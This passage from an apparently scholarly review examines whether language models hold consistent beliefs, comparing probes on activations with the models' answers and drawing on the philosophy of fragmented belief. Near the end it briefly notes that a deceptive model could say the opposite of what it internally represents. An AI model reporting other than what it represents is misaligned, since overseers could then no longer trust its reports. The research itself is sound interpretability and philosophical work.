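To check that their method didn't find hidden verdicts everywhere, Villuri and colleagues also gave the 0.6-billion-parameter model a task it could barely do. An ant starts at the center of a grid and follows a list of moves, and the model must judge whether a given position is where the ant ends up. Each false position was the true endpoint of another ant's path with the same number of moves, so the position alone didn't reveal the answer. The model again answered "yes" every time. For paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, which is close to the absent regime. For paths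 of two or three moves, the figures were 0.587 and 0.704. On these shorter paths, the network had computed part of the answer, but much of that information did not reach the margin.

### The 2019 scores and a lean toward "yes"

A misplaced threshold might also explain the 2019 results on pictures. Ribeiro and colleagues do not consider this, but their data can be used for a rough check. The three visual models did best on necessary conditions, less well on equivalence and worst on mutual exclusion. The paper's appendix lists 21 implied questions about ten randomly chosen pictures. The correct answer is "yes" for all 16 equivalence and necessary-condition questions and "no" for all five mutual exclusion questions. Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *IQ-VQA*, applied the same method to the whole dataset and confirmed that "yes" is the correct answer to equivalence and necessary-condition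 questions.

A tendency to answer "yes" would therefore raise the scores where they were high and lower them where they were low. It would also inflate the averages. Given how many questions of each kind the software could produce, a program that answered "yes" to every implied question would score about 76% on consistency, compared with averages of 72.5% to 75.0% for the three models.

The models were not that crude, since they got 42% to 50% of the mutual exclusion questions right. The fixed-list model answered "yes" correctly to 76.6% of the equivalence questions and wrongly to 57.7% of the mutual exclusion questions. If the margins again follow two bell curves of equal width, their averages are only 0.53 standard deviations apart, and the best threshold would give an accuracy of about 60%. The same calculation gives 64% for the counting model and 62% for the bilinear attention network.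 These are rough estimates, because the two kinds of question come from partly different original questions. They still suggest that moving the threshold would have evened out the scores without making the models consistent. If those networks did hold a correct picture of the scene, most of that information was missing from the margin.

The counting questions support the same conclusion. After correctly counting n objects, the counting model answered "yes" to 77.6% of questions about whether there were n + 1, only slightly below its rate of 81.2% for equivalence questions of all kinds. A threshold can separate true claims from false ones only if their margins differ, and here they may not have differed much. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the model ignored the number in the question, which would explain the similar rates.

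Models that lean less toward "yes" are no more consistent. Goel and colleagues tested three visual models of the same generation, including their own copy of the bilinear attention network. These scored 64% to 70% on equivalence and 60% to 68% on mutual exclusion, so the lean had nearly gone, but their overall consistency was only 65% to 70%. One of them correctly counted a single sailboat, then answered "no" when asked if there was one sailboat, "yes" when asked if there were two, and "no" when asked if there were any. This is the same pattern as in the bird example, which came from a different model, and a lean toward "yes" would not have produced it. When the researchers asked for "the number of sailboats" instead of "how many", the same model answered "2", so its inconsistency was not confined to yes/no questions. The reading models of 2019, which never had to answer yes or no, were about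 as inconsistent as the visual ones.

If a model does lean toward one answer, training may have caused it. A model that learned how often "yes" is the right answer to "Do you see a" questions would start such a question with a high margin for "yes", which the picture would then raise or lower. The threshold offset would be a learned surface correlation, while the changes around it would reflect what the model had registered in the picture, so both explanations can be true of the same answer.

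### Facts that models rank correctly but rarely produce

Yes/no questions are easy for the readout because the right answer is one of two words. When a model has to produce a name, it can fail to give an answer that it would choose if the answer were offered as an option.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured this with about 1,700 questions on who married whom, who made a product, who wrote a book and which label released a musician's records. They drew 1,000 answers to each question from each of three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and added the right answer if it had not come up. They then scored every candidate in several ways and defined a model's knowledge of a fact, relative to a scoring method, as:

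K = correctly ranked pairs ÷ all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

K applies the AUC idea to the candidate answers for one question. Some scoring methods used only the model's outputs, such as the probability that it writes the answer, or that it outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Another used a probe on the model's activations. Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge if the probe gives a higher K than every output-based method.

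One test question asks which company produces the Volvo B58, which is a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and the model Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.012. It never produced the listed answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts. The candidates included two right answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer scored higher in three of the pairs when scored by the probability of writing it, in five when scored by the "True" score, and in all eight when scored by the probe.

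On average, the probe's K was 40% higher than that of the best output-based method, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe scored the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. These facts are concealed, in the sense used in the logic experiment. A threshold offset cannot explain these results, because K depends only on the order of the candidates, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the order.

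However, a probe can rank the answers perfectly and still rate the right one as more likely wrong than right. In the Volvo example, it scored "Volvo Buses" above the alternatives but gave it a probability of only 0.465 of being correct. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the answers that the models had produced, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. When they added the right answers that the models had failed to produce, it reached 32.0%.

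The gap between holding a fact and producing it also appears in much stronger models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it after reading the text that precedes it in the article, and as known only if the model can answer four questions about it, two in each direction. For example, a model might say where Oasis played its first gig but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, even though both answers follow from the same fact.

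GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly. Models were worse at answering reversed questions than direct ones, but just as good at picking the right answer to a reversed question from a list. This is strong evidence that a model can fail an implied question even when it has the fact, but weaker evidence that the fact is held in a single internal state. A model passes the encoding test by supplying the fact in one familiar context, and it could do that with a fact stored in a form it can retrieve only in such contexts.

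Some of these failures occur at the first step of the answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) took questions that 16 open models had answered wrongly and supplied the first token (a word or piece of a word) of the right answer. The models then completed the answer correctly in a fifth to a half of cases. A random first token made them less accurate. The hint gives away part of the answer, because the start of a name rules out most other names, so Sok and colleagues also compared right beginnings with wrong ones of the same type to which the model had assigned equal probability. The models continued the right ones with more confidence.

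The hint worked best on near misses, fixing about two-thirds of the errors in which the right token had been the model's second to fifth choice. It fixed less than a third of those in which more than a thousand other tokens had ranked above the right one. Many of the near misses look like failures of the readout, but the errors in which the right token ranked so low probably involve more than the readout.

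### Clinical hazards and incoherent stories

The largest reported gap between activations and answers comes from medicine. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, 400 messages and case descriptions. Physicians had judged that 144 of these contained a hazard that needed action. A probe trained on the model's activations separated the hazardous cases from the harmless ones with an AUC of 0.982, but the model's written replies flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1%).

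Basu and colleagues subtract the model's detection rate from the probe's AUC and report a gap of 53 percentage points, but the two figures measure different things. An AUC describes a ranking, while a detection rate also depends on the threshold, so a cautious threshold can produce a low detection rate from an excellent ranking. Here the model also raised false alarms on 40 of the 256 harmless cases, so its threshold was not cautious enough to explain the low detection rate. Under the bell-curve assumption, a ranking with an AUC of 0.98 and that many false alarms would detect about 97% of the hazards. If both measurements are sound, the model's replies were based on a much poorer signal than the one the probe found.

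Both measurements have problems. Software looked for phrases such as "call your doctor" in the replies and missed advice to contact "the patient's healthcare provider". With a better list of phrases, the detection rate rises to 72.9%. The probe's task was also easier than it seems. Of the 144 hazards, 132 came from cases that a physician had written for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A classifier that could only tell invented cases from real ones would have an AUC of about 0.83. A probe on the earliest layer, where the network has done little processing of the text, reached 0.96, so differences in wording probably account for most of the result.

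De Langis, Öncel and colleagues used a better-controlled design in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2026). They gave six models 25 pairs of short stories that were identical except for one passage. In one version, Mary has been a strict vegetarian for ten years, and in the other she has never worried about her diet. In both, she then orders a cheeseburger. Since the critical sentence is the same in both versions, a probe cannot use its wording to tell them apart.

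Probes on the activations at the end of that sentence distinguished incoherent stories from coherent ones with 80% to 96% accuracy. By the end of the story, accuracy had fallen to between 60% and 82%. When the researchers asked the models to rate coherence from 1 to 7, most gave the two versions nearly the same ratings. The smaller Qwen 2.5 model gave the coherent stories an average of 6.63 and the incoherent ones 6.61. The largest Llama model separated them best, with averages of 6.47 and 4.61. It also had one of the strongest signals at the end of the story, which suggests that the other models had lost the information by the time they had to rate the stories. But a language model can still use its activations for earlier words, so a weak signal at the end does not prove that the information was lost.

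De Langis and colleagues also tested a third version of the story, taken from earlier research on human readers, in which Mary's friend Joan has mistaken her for somebody else who is a vegetarian. The cheeseburger is still unexpected after all the talk of health food, but it no longer contradicts anything. If the probes were detecting incoherence, they should have separated this version from the incoherent one. Their accuracy was between 41% and 64%, where guessing would give 50%. The activations seem mainly to have reflected how unexpected the cheeseburger was. They could do so even if the model didn't represent Mary as a vegetarian, so a successful probe may have detected something correlated with a judgment of incoherence rather than the judgment itself.

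### Information that the model may not use

The same doubt applies to the logic experiment. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises and trained a probe on the conclusions alone, it still reached an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 when the model could read the premises. Nobody can tell whether a conclusion follows from missing premises, so this probe must have relied on how plausible the conclusions sounded. False conclusions made by negating a true one were especially easy to spot. For conclusions in which people or things had swapped roles, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. The network does represent something about the logic, but a good part of the overall AUC of 0.962 comes from how plausible the conclusions sound.

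Probes do even less well when the model writes its own conclusions. Villuri and colleagues compared them with a classifier that used only ten simple features of the written answer, such as its length and whether it was complete. When another model graded the answers of a 4-billion-parameter model, the simple classifier predicted their correctness with an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe on the activations. Wrong answers were often fragments, recognizable from the text alone. Researchers who let a model write freely therefore have to rule out such cues before they can conclude that its activations contain hidden knowledge.

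Even if a probe reads the right information, that does not show that the network uses it. This objection has less force against the margin, which the model computes itself and uses to choose its answer, but it applies fully to anything a probe finds beyond the margin. In the logic task, the probe's AUC exceeded the margin's by 0.076 for the smallest model and 0.008 for the 8-billion one, so most of the supposedly hidden verdict was available from the margin alone. Other tasks may differ. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports that probes can detect errors missed by several measures of a model's output confidence, none of which had an AUC above 0.70. However, those measures reflect how sure a model is of its next words, not its margin on a direct question about the error.

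Basu and colleagues tested this directly by editing the activations, which Villuri and colleagues did not do. They identified 3,695 internal features that were either more or less active in hazardous cases, but setting the 20 most relevant to the levels typical of detected hazards changed none of the model's verdicts. Their best method, which pushed the activations toward those of correctly flagged cases, corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had detected. Evidently, either the model's replies depended on much that the probe's success did not reveal, or the edits were too crude to change the relevant activations.

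### From single verdicts to implied questions

The logic experiment supports the view more directly than any of the others, but it covers only artificial problems and models of at most 8 billion parameters. It also scores one verdict at a time, whereas a contradiction involves two. Correcting a model's threshold can make it more accurate but less consistent on some pairs of claims. A model that answers "yes" to everything never contradicts itself on two equivalent claims, and always does so on a claim and its negation. If a new threshold makes it right 81% of the time, and its errors on two equivalent claims are independent, its answers to them will agree in 0.81² + 0.19², or 69%, of cases, down from 100%. Consistency would stay high only if the margins on the two claims rose and fell together, as they should if both came from one internal state.

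Villuri and colleagues came close to testing such a pair when they negated the question, which switched every right answer from "yes" to "no" or from "no" to "yes". The 0.6-billion-parameter model still answered mostly "yes", so it usually affirmed both that a conclusion followed and that it did not. A misplaced threshold would explain this if the model's ranking of the conclusions had reversed when the question was negated. But 32 of its 40 "no" answers were for false conclusions, where the right answer was now "yes". The model seems to have ranked the conclusions as though the negation were not there. If its other margins followed the same order, recentering them would produce more wrong answers, and the contradictions would remain.

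In that case, the failure occurs before the readout, in how the model processes the question. The network may have evaluated the conclusion correctly but never connected the result to the word "not", just as a visual network may count one bird but never connect the count to the "1" in "Is there 1 bird?".

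## The view that a model holds several partial world models

A visual network might keep one record of a scene for counting questions and another for yes/no questions, as the design of the counting model allows. Each record could be orderly and support sensible answers to many questions of its kind, but nothing would make the two agree. If one record contained a single bird and the other contained two, the network's answers could contradict each other even if each answer matched its record perfectly.

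Holding several partial world models is different from holding a single state and reporting it badly. A better readout will end the contradictions if there is only one state and it is right, but if there are two and they conflict, it will reproduce the conflict, and the remedy is to correct one record or connect it to the other. Editing the activations would also have different effects. Changing the number of birds in a single state should change every answer about the birds, whereas changing a separate record behind the counting answers should leave the yes/no answers unchanged.

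Philosophers call this kind of arrangement fragmentation. They developed the idea to explain people whose beliefs conflict.

### Nassau Street and the railway

The best-known example comes from the philosopher David Lewis's 1982 paper *Logic for Equivocators*, and *Fragmented Models of Belief* (Egan, 2021) retells it. Lewis used to believe that the train tracks in Princeton ran roughly north–south, that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees, so the three beliefs cannot all be true.

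In Egan's account of the example, Lewis would point across the street when asked for north on Nassau Street, but along the tracks when asked on the train. In either place he would say that the other ran parallel, and he would set off at right angles to reach it. Egan argues that this behavior fits two consistent maps and does not fit a single, inconsistent set of beliefs. On one map the street and the tracks both run east–west, and on the other they both run north–south. In Lewis's words, the body of belief "appears now as one consistent corpus, now as another". It is hard to say how someone who believed in a geometrically impossible town would act, but Lewis acts normally in each place.

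Egan borrows an image for this view from the philosopher Seth Yalcin, who compares belief to an atlas from which people choose a map to steer by. The choice of map cannot depend only on where a person is. In a case that Egan adapts from Robert Stalnaker, Ron plays expert chess while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice about their own games. Because he does both at once, his moves and his advice must draw on different beliefs. For a question-answering model, the choice of map could depend on the form of the question.

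Fragments don't have to conflict, since one may lack what another contains. Egan's Lucille cannot name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but if asked whether the name was Gretl, she says yes at once. In *Fragmentation and information access* (2019), the philosophers Elga and Rayo compare such memories to phone books. A reverse phone book has the same listings as an ordinary one but is sorted by number, and hackers in the early 1980s prized it for finding the name behind a number. Their character Jack can say that Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H, but when asked who lives in 23-H, he can't remember.

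They describe Jack with an access table, which lists the information a person can use under each condition. Jack's has "Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H" in the row for being given a name, and nothing relevant in the row for being given an apartment number. A similar table for the bird answers would look like this:

| Question | Model's answer | Information that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| "How many birds?" | "1" | one bird |
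| "Is there 1 bird?" | "no" | two birds, or none |
| "Are there 2 birds?" | "yes" | two birds |
| "Are there any birds?" | "no" | no birds |

Elga and Rayo deliberately leave the mechanism behind an access table open, so that the same table could describe creatures with very different minds. A network with several records could have the same table as a network with one record and a readout that garbles it for certain questions. Lewis also left the mechanism open, attributing fragmentation to how people store their beliefs or how they use them. The claim about models is narrower than the philosophical one because it requires separate sources inside the network, and the model's answers alone can't establish that those exist.

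The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers fragmentation a promising account of people who fail to put together what they know, such as a chess player who overlooks an easy checkmate. But he also calls it a crude simplification.

### Inconsistent beliefs in people

Researchers have surprisingly little good evidence that people hold inconsistent beliefs at the same time. One well-known finding was that belief in the murder of Princess Diana correlated with belief that she had faked her own death. Later research found that the correlation came almost entirely from people who rejected both stories. In *Do Whales Have Hair?*, Sommer and Lombrozo therefore looked for inconsistencies in ordinary knowledge.

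Researchers asked 500 American adults sets of three related questions, such as "Do whales have hair?", "Are whales mammals?" and "Do all mammals have hair?" Half the study used this order, in which the first question gives no hint of the other two. The other half reversed it, so that people had just thought about mammals and hair when they reached the question about whales. Participants could answer "I don't know", and the researchers never counted a set with that answer as inconsistent. In the first order, 20.5% of participants gave inconsistent answers, compared with 8% in the reversed order. Those who had been inconsistent were much more likely to want to change an answer when they saw all three together.

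Some participants might have changed how they read a question rather than what they believed. To check, Sommer and Lombrozo ran a second study with 274 people that included questions designed to cause this. For instance, many people agree that all ducks lay eggs because they take the question to be about species, not about male ducks. Only 8% of participants who gave inconsistent answers to such questions blamed their own answers, compared with 42% for questions like the one about whales. In the second study, 8% of all participants met the strictest standard for having held inconsistent beliefs, which required them to give inconsistent answers, choose to revise, and blame their own answer.

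Sommer and Lombrozo doubt that fragmentation explains this. If people sort their beliefs by topic, all three questions about whales should fall in the same fragment. If each statement has its own fragment, the fragments explain nothing. They favor a simpler account, in which people's beliefs are normally inconsistent because nobody can check every belief against every other. People repair only the conflicts between beliefs that come to mind together.

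This account drops the compartments but keeps the claim that nothing forces different beliefs to agree. It also fits the visual models of 2019, which answered each question without any record of their other answers and so had no chance to repair conflicts between them.

### Working out a sum and checking one

Researchers can look inside a language model for separate mechanisms, which they can't easily do with people. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) did this for simple addition. They gave four small models (1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters) short worked solutions, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", and had each model judge whether the solution was valid.

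All four models could complete every sum correctly. When only one of the two results in a solution was wrong, so that the numbers didn't match, the models' average accuracy ranged from about 60% to 99%. But all four struggled when the same wrong number appeared twice, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples". Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the weakest, got only 12.4% of these cases right, because it tended to accept the wrong solutions. A model that accepts 16 fails an implied question, since it completes the same sum with 13.

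Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the failure to a few attention heads, which are components that carry information from one position in the text to another. These heads, in the lower and middle layers, compare the digits of the two results, and the model's verdict depends heavily on whether they match. A probe could read the correct sum from Qwen's activations only in higher layers, too late for the comparison to use it. When the researchers added the activations from a high layer to those of an early one, the model's accuracy on the doubled errors rose by about 81 percentage points, and its accuracy on solutions with a single error did not fall markedly.

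The improvement came from connecting two processes that had run separately, as the fragmentation view would predict, and not from a better readout of the verdict. But only one of the processes represents the sum. The other checks whether two numbers look alike, which is the kind of shortcut the sceptical view describes. Each view therefore explains part of the case, which is not an example of two conflicting pictures of the same thing.

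### How Claude checks the color of a banana

A more promising example of two sources for one fact comes from *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at Anthropic asked the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku a yes-or-no question about whether the color of a banana is yellow. They expected the model to retrieve the banana's color and compare it with the color in the question, but found no clear evidence that it did.

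One group of attention heads responded when the color suited a banana, and another responded when it didn't. Both groups compared the color word directly with features for "banana". Kamath and colleagues then edited the input to these heads, weakening a "yellow" feature and strengthening a "red" one, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Changing a "No" to a "Yes" took a stronger edit. They suggest that several heads may each check a different aspect of a claim and that a "Yes" requires every check to pass, whereas one clear mismatch may be enough for a "No".

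The same heads also helped distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". They relied on features that respond to numbers five apart, again with no clear sign that the model had computed the sum first. Kamath and colleagues see this as support for the earlier finding that models use distinct mechanisms to compute an answer and to check one.

Josh Batson, one of the paper's authors, discussed this research in *MIT Technology Review* in January 2026. The Decoder's short news item about the article, *AI models don't have a unified "self"*, reported that Claude uses one mechanism to know that bananas are yellow and another, unconnected one to confirm the statement "Bananas are yellow". The Anthropic paper does not claim this much. It traces how the model checks a color but not how it names one, so it never compares two complete mechanisms. The attention heads that do the checking also use general features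 for "banana", which the model may well use to name the color too.

Anthropic has published a worked example about a banana and a shorter one about addition. Both come from one model, and Kamath and colleagues call the conclusion preliminary. The banana example makes separate storage plausible, because the heads themselves seem to encode which colors suit a banana. The model may therefore have two sources of the same fact, but the paper reports no case in which it named one color and affirmed another. The model does contradict itself in the addition example, but only one source there represents the sum.

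### Batson's comparison with a book

The Decoder also quotes Batson's comparison to a book that describes pizza as the best food on page five and pasta as the best food on page 17. To a reader who wants to know what the book really thinks, Batson replies, "It's a book!" The Decoder concludes that it may be a category error to expect a language model to be coherent in the way a person is.

The comparison does not show that models have no beliefs. A book has no beliefs even when all its pages agree, so contradiction can't be the reason it has none. A better reason is that a book cannot use its sentences to answer a question that no page covers, whereas a language model does produce new answers from what it has stored. Lewis's two maps conflicted as plainly as the two pages, yet he would have used each to get around Princeton, and it would be odd to conclude that he had no beliefs about Nassau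 Street.

Batson's point is more persuasive against the idea that all of a model's answers come from one believer. When two cooks write a book together, each can have a sincere favorite dish without the book having one. If a model's answers come from separate sources, there may likewise be no fact about which of two conflicting answers is the model's real view. The contradiction alone doesn't establish even this, because Lewis was one person and his beliefs still conflicted. At most, a contradiction of this kind could rule out a single body of belief that guides every answer.

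Batson also describes talking to Claude until it "wanders off" and something else takes its place. That would be a change of character during a conversation. This differs from the disunity in the banana case, where the same model would have both mechanisms available from the start.

### Mistakes that survive rewording

If a model has separate sources of information, their correct answers would agree, but their mistakes should differ. *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) therefore examines GPT-4o's mistakes. The model made the same mistakes when Wolfram and Schein reworded a prompt or translated it, but it often gave inconsistent answers to substantially different prompts that relied on the same underlying information. They conclude that GPT-4o's answers may not reflect a single universal world model.

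A hypothetical example shows why this pattern fits the fragmentation view. A model always gives Rome's latitude as 39 degrees, in English or in Italian, and New York's as 41, yet it reliably and correctly answers that Rome is farther north. The stable mistake about latitude is hard to attribute to chance or the wording of one prompt, and a single record, reported faithfully, could not produce both answers. Two records could, if one held latitudes and the other held the order of cities from north to south.

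Other explanations would also fit. A common error in the training data could produce the same wrong latitude in every language, even if the model had no map at all. The model could also have a single map and go wrong on one task because that task requires extra steps. If the mistakes on both tasks stay the same when the questions are reworded, and the mistakes within each task are consistent with one another, each task probably has its own source. If the mistakes on one task change with each rewording, the extra steps are a more likely cause.

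Language models can also have Jack's trouble with Beatrice Ogden, which Berglund and colleagues named the reversal curse in 2023. They found that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often could not supply A when asked about B. In 2026, Calderon and colleagues found that models still had trouble with reversed questions. The models they tested could recognize many answers that they failed to produce, much as Lucille recognizes the name Gretl.

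Such one-way recall is fragmentation in Elga and Rayo's sense, but it is weak evidence for separate records, because a single record with one-way access would behave the same way. It is also a gap rather than a conflict, since Jack has no false belief about who lives in 23-H.

### What the view predicts

The three explanations for inconsistent answers make different predictions, at least in their simplest forms:

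| Test | Surface correlations | One state, badly reported | Several partial states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword a question but keep its form | mistakes often change | mistakes may change | mistakes stay the same |
| Train a probe on one form of question and use it on another | it finds little in either | it works on both | it fails on the second |
| Edit the state behind one form of answer | there is no such state | both forms of answer change | only one form changes |

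The first test, which is the easiest and least decisive, requires contradictions that return whenever the tester asks the same two forms of question. Differences between separate runs of one model would not count. The test is less decisive because a surface correlation can also be stable. The vision-language models that wrongly said a parrot or a rabbit had the usual number of parts kept making that mistake when the question no longer named the animal.

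For the second test, a researcher could train a probe to detect exactly one bird while the network processes "How many birds?", then apply it while the network processes "Is there 1 bird?" If the network uses a different record for the second question, the probe should fail. But it could also fail because the network holds the same information in a different form or layer. If the probe fails, the researcher therefore also needs the third test, which changes the count inside the network and checks which answers change with it.

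### The objection that fragments explain too much

The four bird answers required at least three different records. If fragmentation allowed a separate record for every question, it could fit any set of answers and so would explain none of them. Egan acknowledges this danger and argues that the theory needs principled limits on how finely it divides behavior.

In *Against fragmentation*, Norby thinks that the problem is fatal. To predict what Lewis will do, one has to know which of his fragments is active. But if "active" only means that the fragment is guiding his behavior, the theory reduces to the claim that people act as if something is true when they are disposed to act as if it is true. Psychologists can discover when people retrieve a memory. For example, someone who can't recall the capital of Oregon may remember it on seeing the letters "Sal". Norby argues that such discoveries would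 fully explain the behavior without fragments. The cues that prompt recall also differ from one memory to the next, so they are unlikely to divide beliefs into stable compartments.

Norby also considers a weaker claim, that people act on each of their beliefs in some circumstances. But people also sometimes act on mental states that aren't beliefs. A person may know that a man's tooth isn't gold and still talk about "the man with the gold tooth" to keep a conversation moving. A language model that goes along with a user's mistaken description could contradict itself later for a similar reason, without having a second record of the facts.

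Elga and Rayo agree that a table with a row for every situation would be a mere list. Their rows have to be narrow enough to capture most of what a person does and broad enough to describe it systematically. A tester can apply that standard to a model by using some of its answers to set up the rows and then predicting the rest. Suppose the tester proposes that all yes/no questions draw on a record of two birds. That accounts for the model answering "no" when asked about one bird and "yes" when asked about two, and it predicts "yes" to "Is there more than one bird?" It also predicts "yes" to "Are there any birds?", but the model answered "no", so the proposal is wrong. Adding a row just for that question would fit the answer without predicting it.

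With a neural network, researchers can also define "active" independently of the answer. Kamath and colleagues measured how strongly particular heads attended to "banana", then found the same heads responding in the expected way to a sum. A mechanism they had identified with one question helped to explain the answer to a very different one. Norby could reply that the heads explain the answers and the word "fragment" adds nothing. Even if that is true, a model whose answers come from separate mechanisms, with nothing to make them agree, would still fit this view.

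## Whether having beliefs requires consistent answers

If someone says that whales are mammals, that all mammals have hair and that whales have none, we still think they have beliefs about whales. But when a model gives inconsistent answers like these, sceptics conclude that it has no beliefs on the subject. Whether they are right depends partly on what a belief is, and philosophers disagree about how much consistency belief requires.

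Having a belief is also different from having a representation. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent the world, because researchers can read facts about it from the models' activations and change the models' outputs by editing those activations. But they leave open whether the models have beliefs, since nearly every theory of belief also requires beliefs to guide action.

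### Three accounts of belief

Interpretationists, such as the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system has beliefs if attributing beliefs and desires to it is the best way to explain its behavior. Its desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to succeed. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) borrows this view from Dennett's discussion of raccoons. Scientists could call a raccoon's internal state a "registration" instead of a belief, but they would still predict its behavior by working out what the raccoon takes to be true.

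The bird answers do badly on this test. The belief that there is exactly one bird predicts "1", "yes" to one bird, "no" to two and "yes" to any, and only the first of these matches what the model said. The belief that there are two birds and the belief that there are none each predict two of the four answers correctly. No belief about the number of birds predicts more than half of the answers, so an interpretationist should say that the model has no belief about how many birds are in that photograph, though this is little evidence about its beliefs on other subjects.

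Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that a belief is an internal state that represents something and helps produce behavior in the right way. A network could have such a state for one bird and still give the four answers about the bird if something went wrong between that state and the output. But Goldstein and Levinstein doubt that a representation counts as a belief if it doesn't guide behavior consistently across prompts. Fodor also required a thinker's internal states to lead to one another in roughly logical ways. A state that produced "1" but never affected the yes/no answers would represent the bird without clearly being a belief about it.

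On Eric Schwitzgebel's dispositional account, someone believes something if they fit the profile people expect of a believer, for example by saying it when asked, acting on it and drawing the obvious conclusions. The fit can be partial, so there are in-between cases in which it is wrong to say simply that someone believes a thing or that they don't. Lucille might be such a case, because she can't name the youngest von Trapp child but recognizes the name Gretl at once. The bird model fits the profile of believing there is one bird in only one respect, which is too little even for an in-between case.

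Goldstein and Levinstein consider unstable answers potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs, and suggest two replies. One is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. This is plausible for a long game of chess, but if every question starts a new conversation, no agent answers twice, so none can contradict itself. The other reply is that a model has stable beliefs but gives different answers to please different users. Without independent evidence of what the model believes, this reply could excuse any contradiction.

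A few contradictions also matter less when a system does much more than answer questions. Goldstein and Levinstein point to coding agents, which break a large task into parts, edit several files, run tests and change their plans when something fails. It is natural to explain this behavior by what the agent takes the state of the code to be. The 2019 visual models only answered questions, so an interpretationist had only their answers as evidence.

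### Four criteria for a belief inside a model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, prefer to look inside the model. Researchers can find out what a person believes by offering bets, but a language model can't collect its winnings and may not want them. On the other hand, researchers can inspect and edit every number in its activations. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four criteria for judging whether a state that a probe has found is like a belief:

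| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | the state is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer |
| Coherence | it respects logic, and rewording a claim doesn't change it |
| Uniformity | the same method of reading it works across different subjects |
| Use | the model relies on it in producing its output |

Each criterion is a matter of degree. Herrmann and Levinstein don't expect perfect coherence, because people lack it too and are still coherent enough that it is useful to talk about their beliefs.

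Accuracy alone is too weak a standard for belief. In earlier research, Levinstein and Herrmann examined a probe that separated true statements from false ones with over 80% accuracy on a set of common facts that contained no negated sentences. When they added statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negations. The probe had detected something that correlated with truth in the original statements but not in the new ones.

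Researchers can test coherence without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer will still hold that it is either even or odd. But many properties besides belief obey the same logic. For example, the sentences that are true in an imaginary world are consistent with one another, including any negations and combinations among them. A probe that looks only for coherence could therefore find a state that tracks what is true in that world, what most Westerners believe, or what is both true and easy to look up. These properties largely agree with truth on everyday facts, so adding a test of accuracy doesn't fully separate them.

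Uniformity and use help narrow down which internal states could count as beliefs. If a state tracks truth for cities but not for numbers, the model has no single belief-like state, though it may still keep track of what is true piecemeal, as the fragmentation view holds. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge weak evidence against uniformity in real models, where the pattern that marks a true statement can differ between positive and negative sentences about the same cities. They also admit that the uniformity requirement is partly for convenience, since a state that changed form with every subject would be little help to researchers.

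To illustrate use, they imagine a model that advises someone leaving the house in the rain to take an umbrella instead of a newspaper. If researchers shift the model's internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward false and it then recommends the newspaper, the model was relying on that representation. This is hard to test in general because a belief affects behavior only in combination with goals, so an honest model and a deceptive one would say opposite things based on the same belief.

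All four criteria apply to an internal state, not directly to the model's answers, so a model could satisfy them well and still contradict itself, as long as it usually relied on that state. The taxi network trained on random walks is close to an example. It had an accurate map and used it to steer, but sometimes lost track of its location late in a ride.

### Whether models ought to be coherent

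In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether a contradiction is a fault in a language model. A norm of coherence is a rule such as "don't believe both a claim and its negation". A person who breaks this rule is irrational, but a toaster can't be irrational because the rule doesn't apply to it.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that whether norms of coherence apply to a model depends on what its internal states are for. A belief is defective if it is false, but there is nothing wrong with someone who isn't a chef imagining that they run the kitchen of a French restaurant. The states of a language model that has only learned to predict text are more like imaginings. They work well if they help the model predict the next word, and a false but simple picture of the world might do that best. The text the model learns from is also full of contradictions,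 so reproducing them is part of the task. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such a model may have a world model but has no beliefs, and that norms of coherence don't apply to it.

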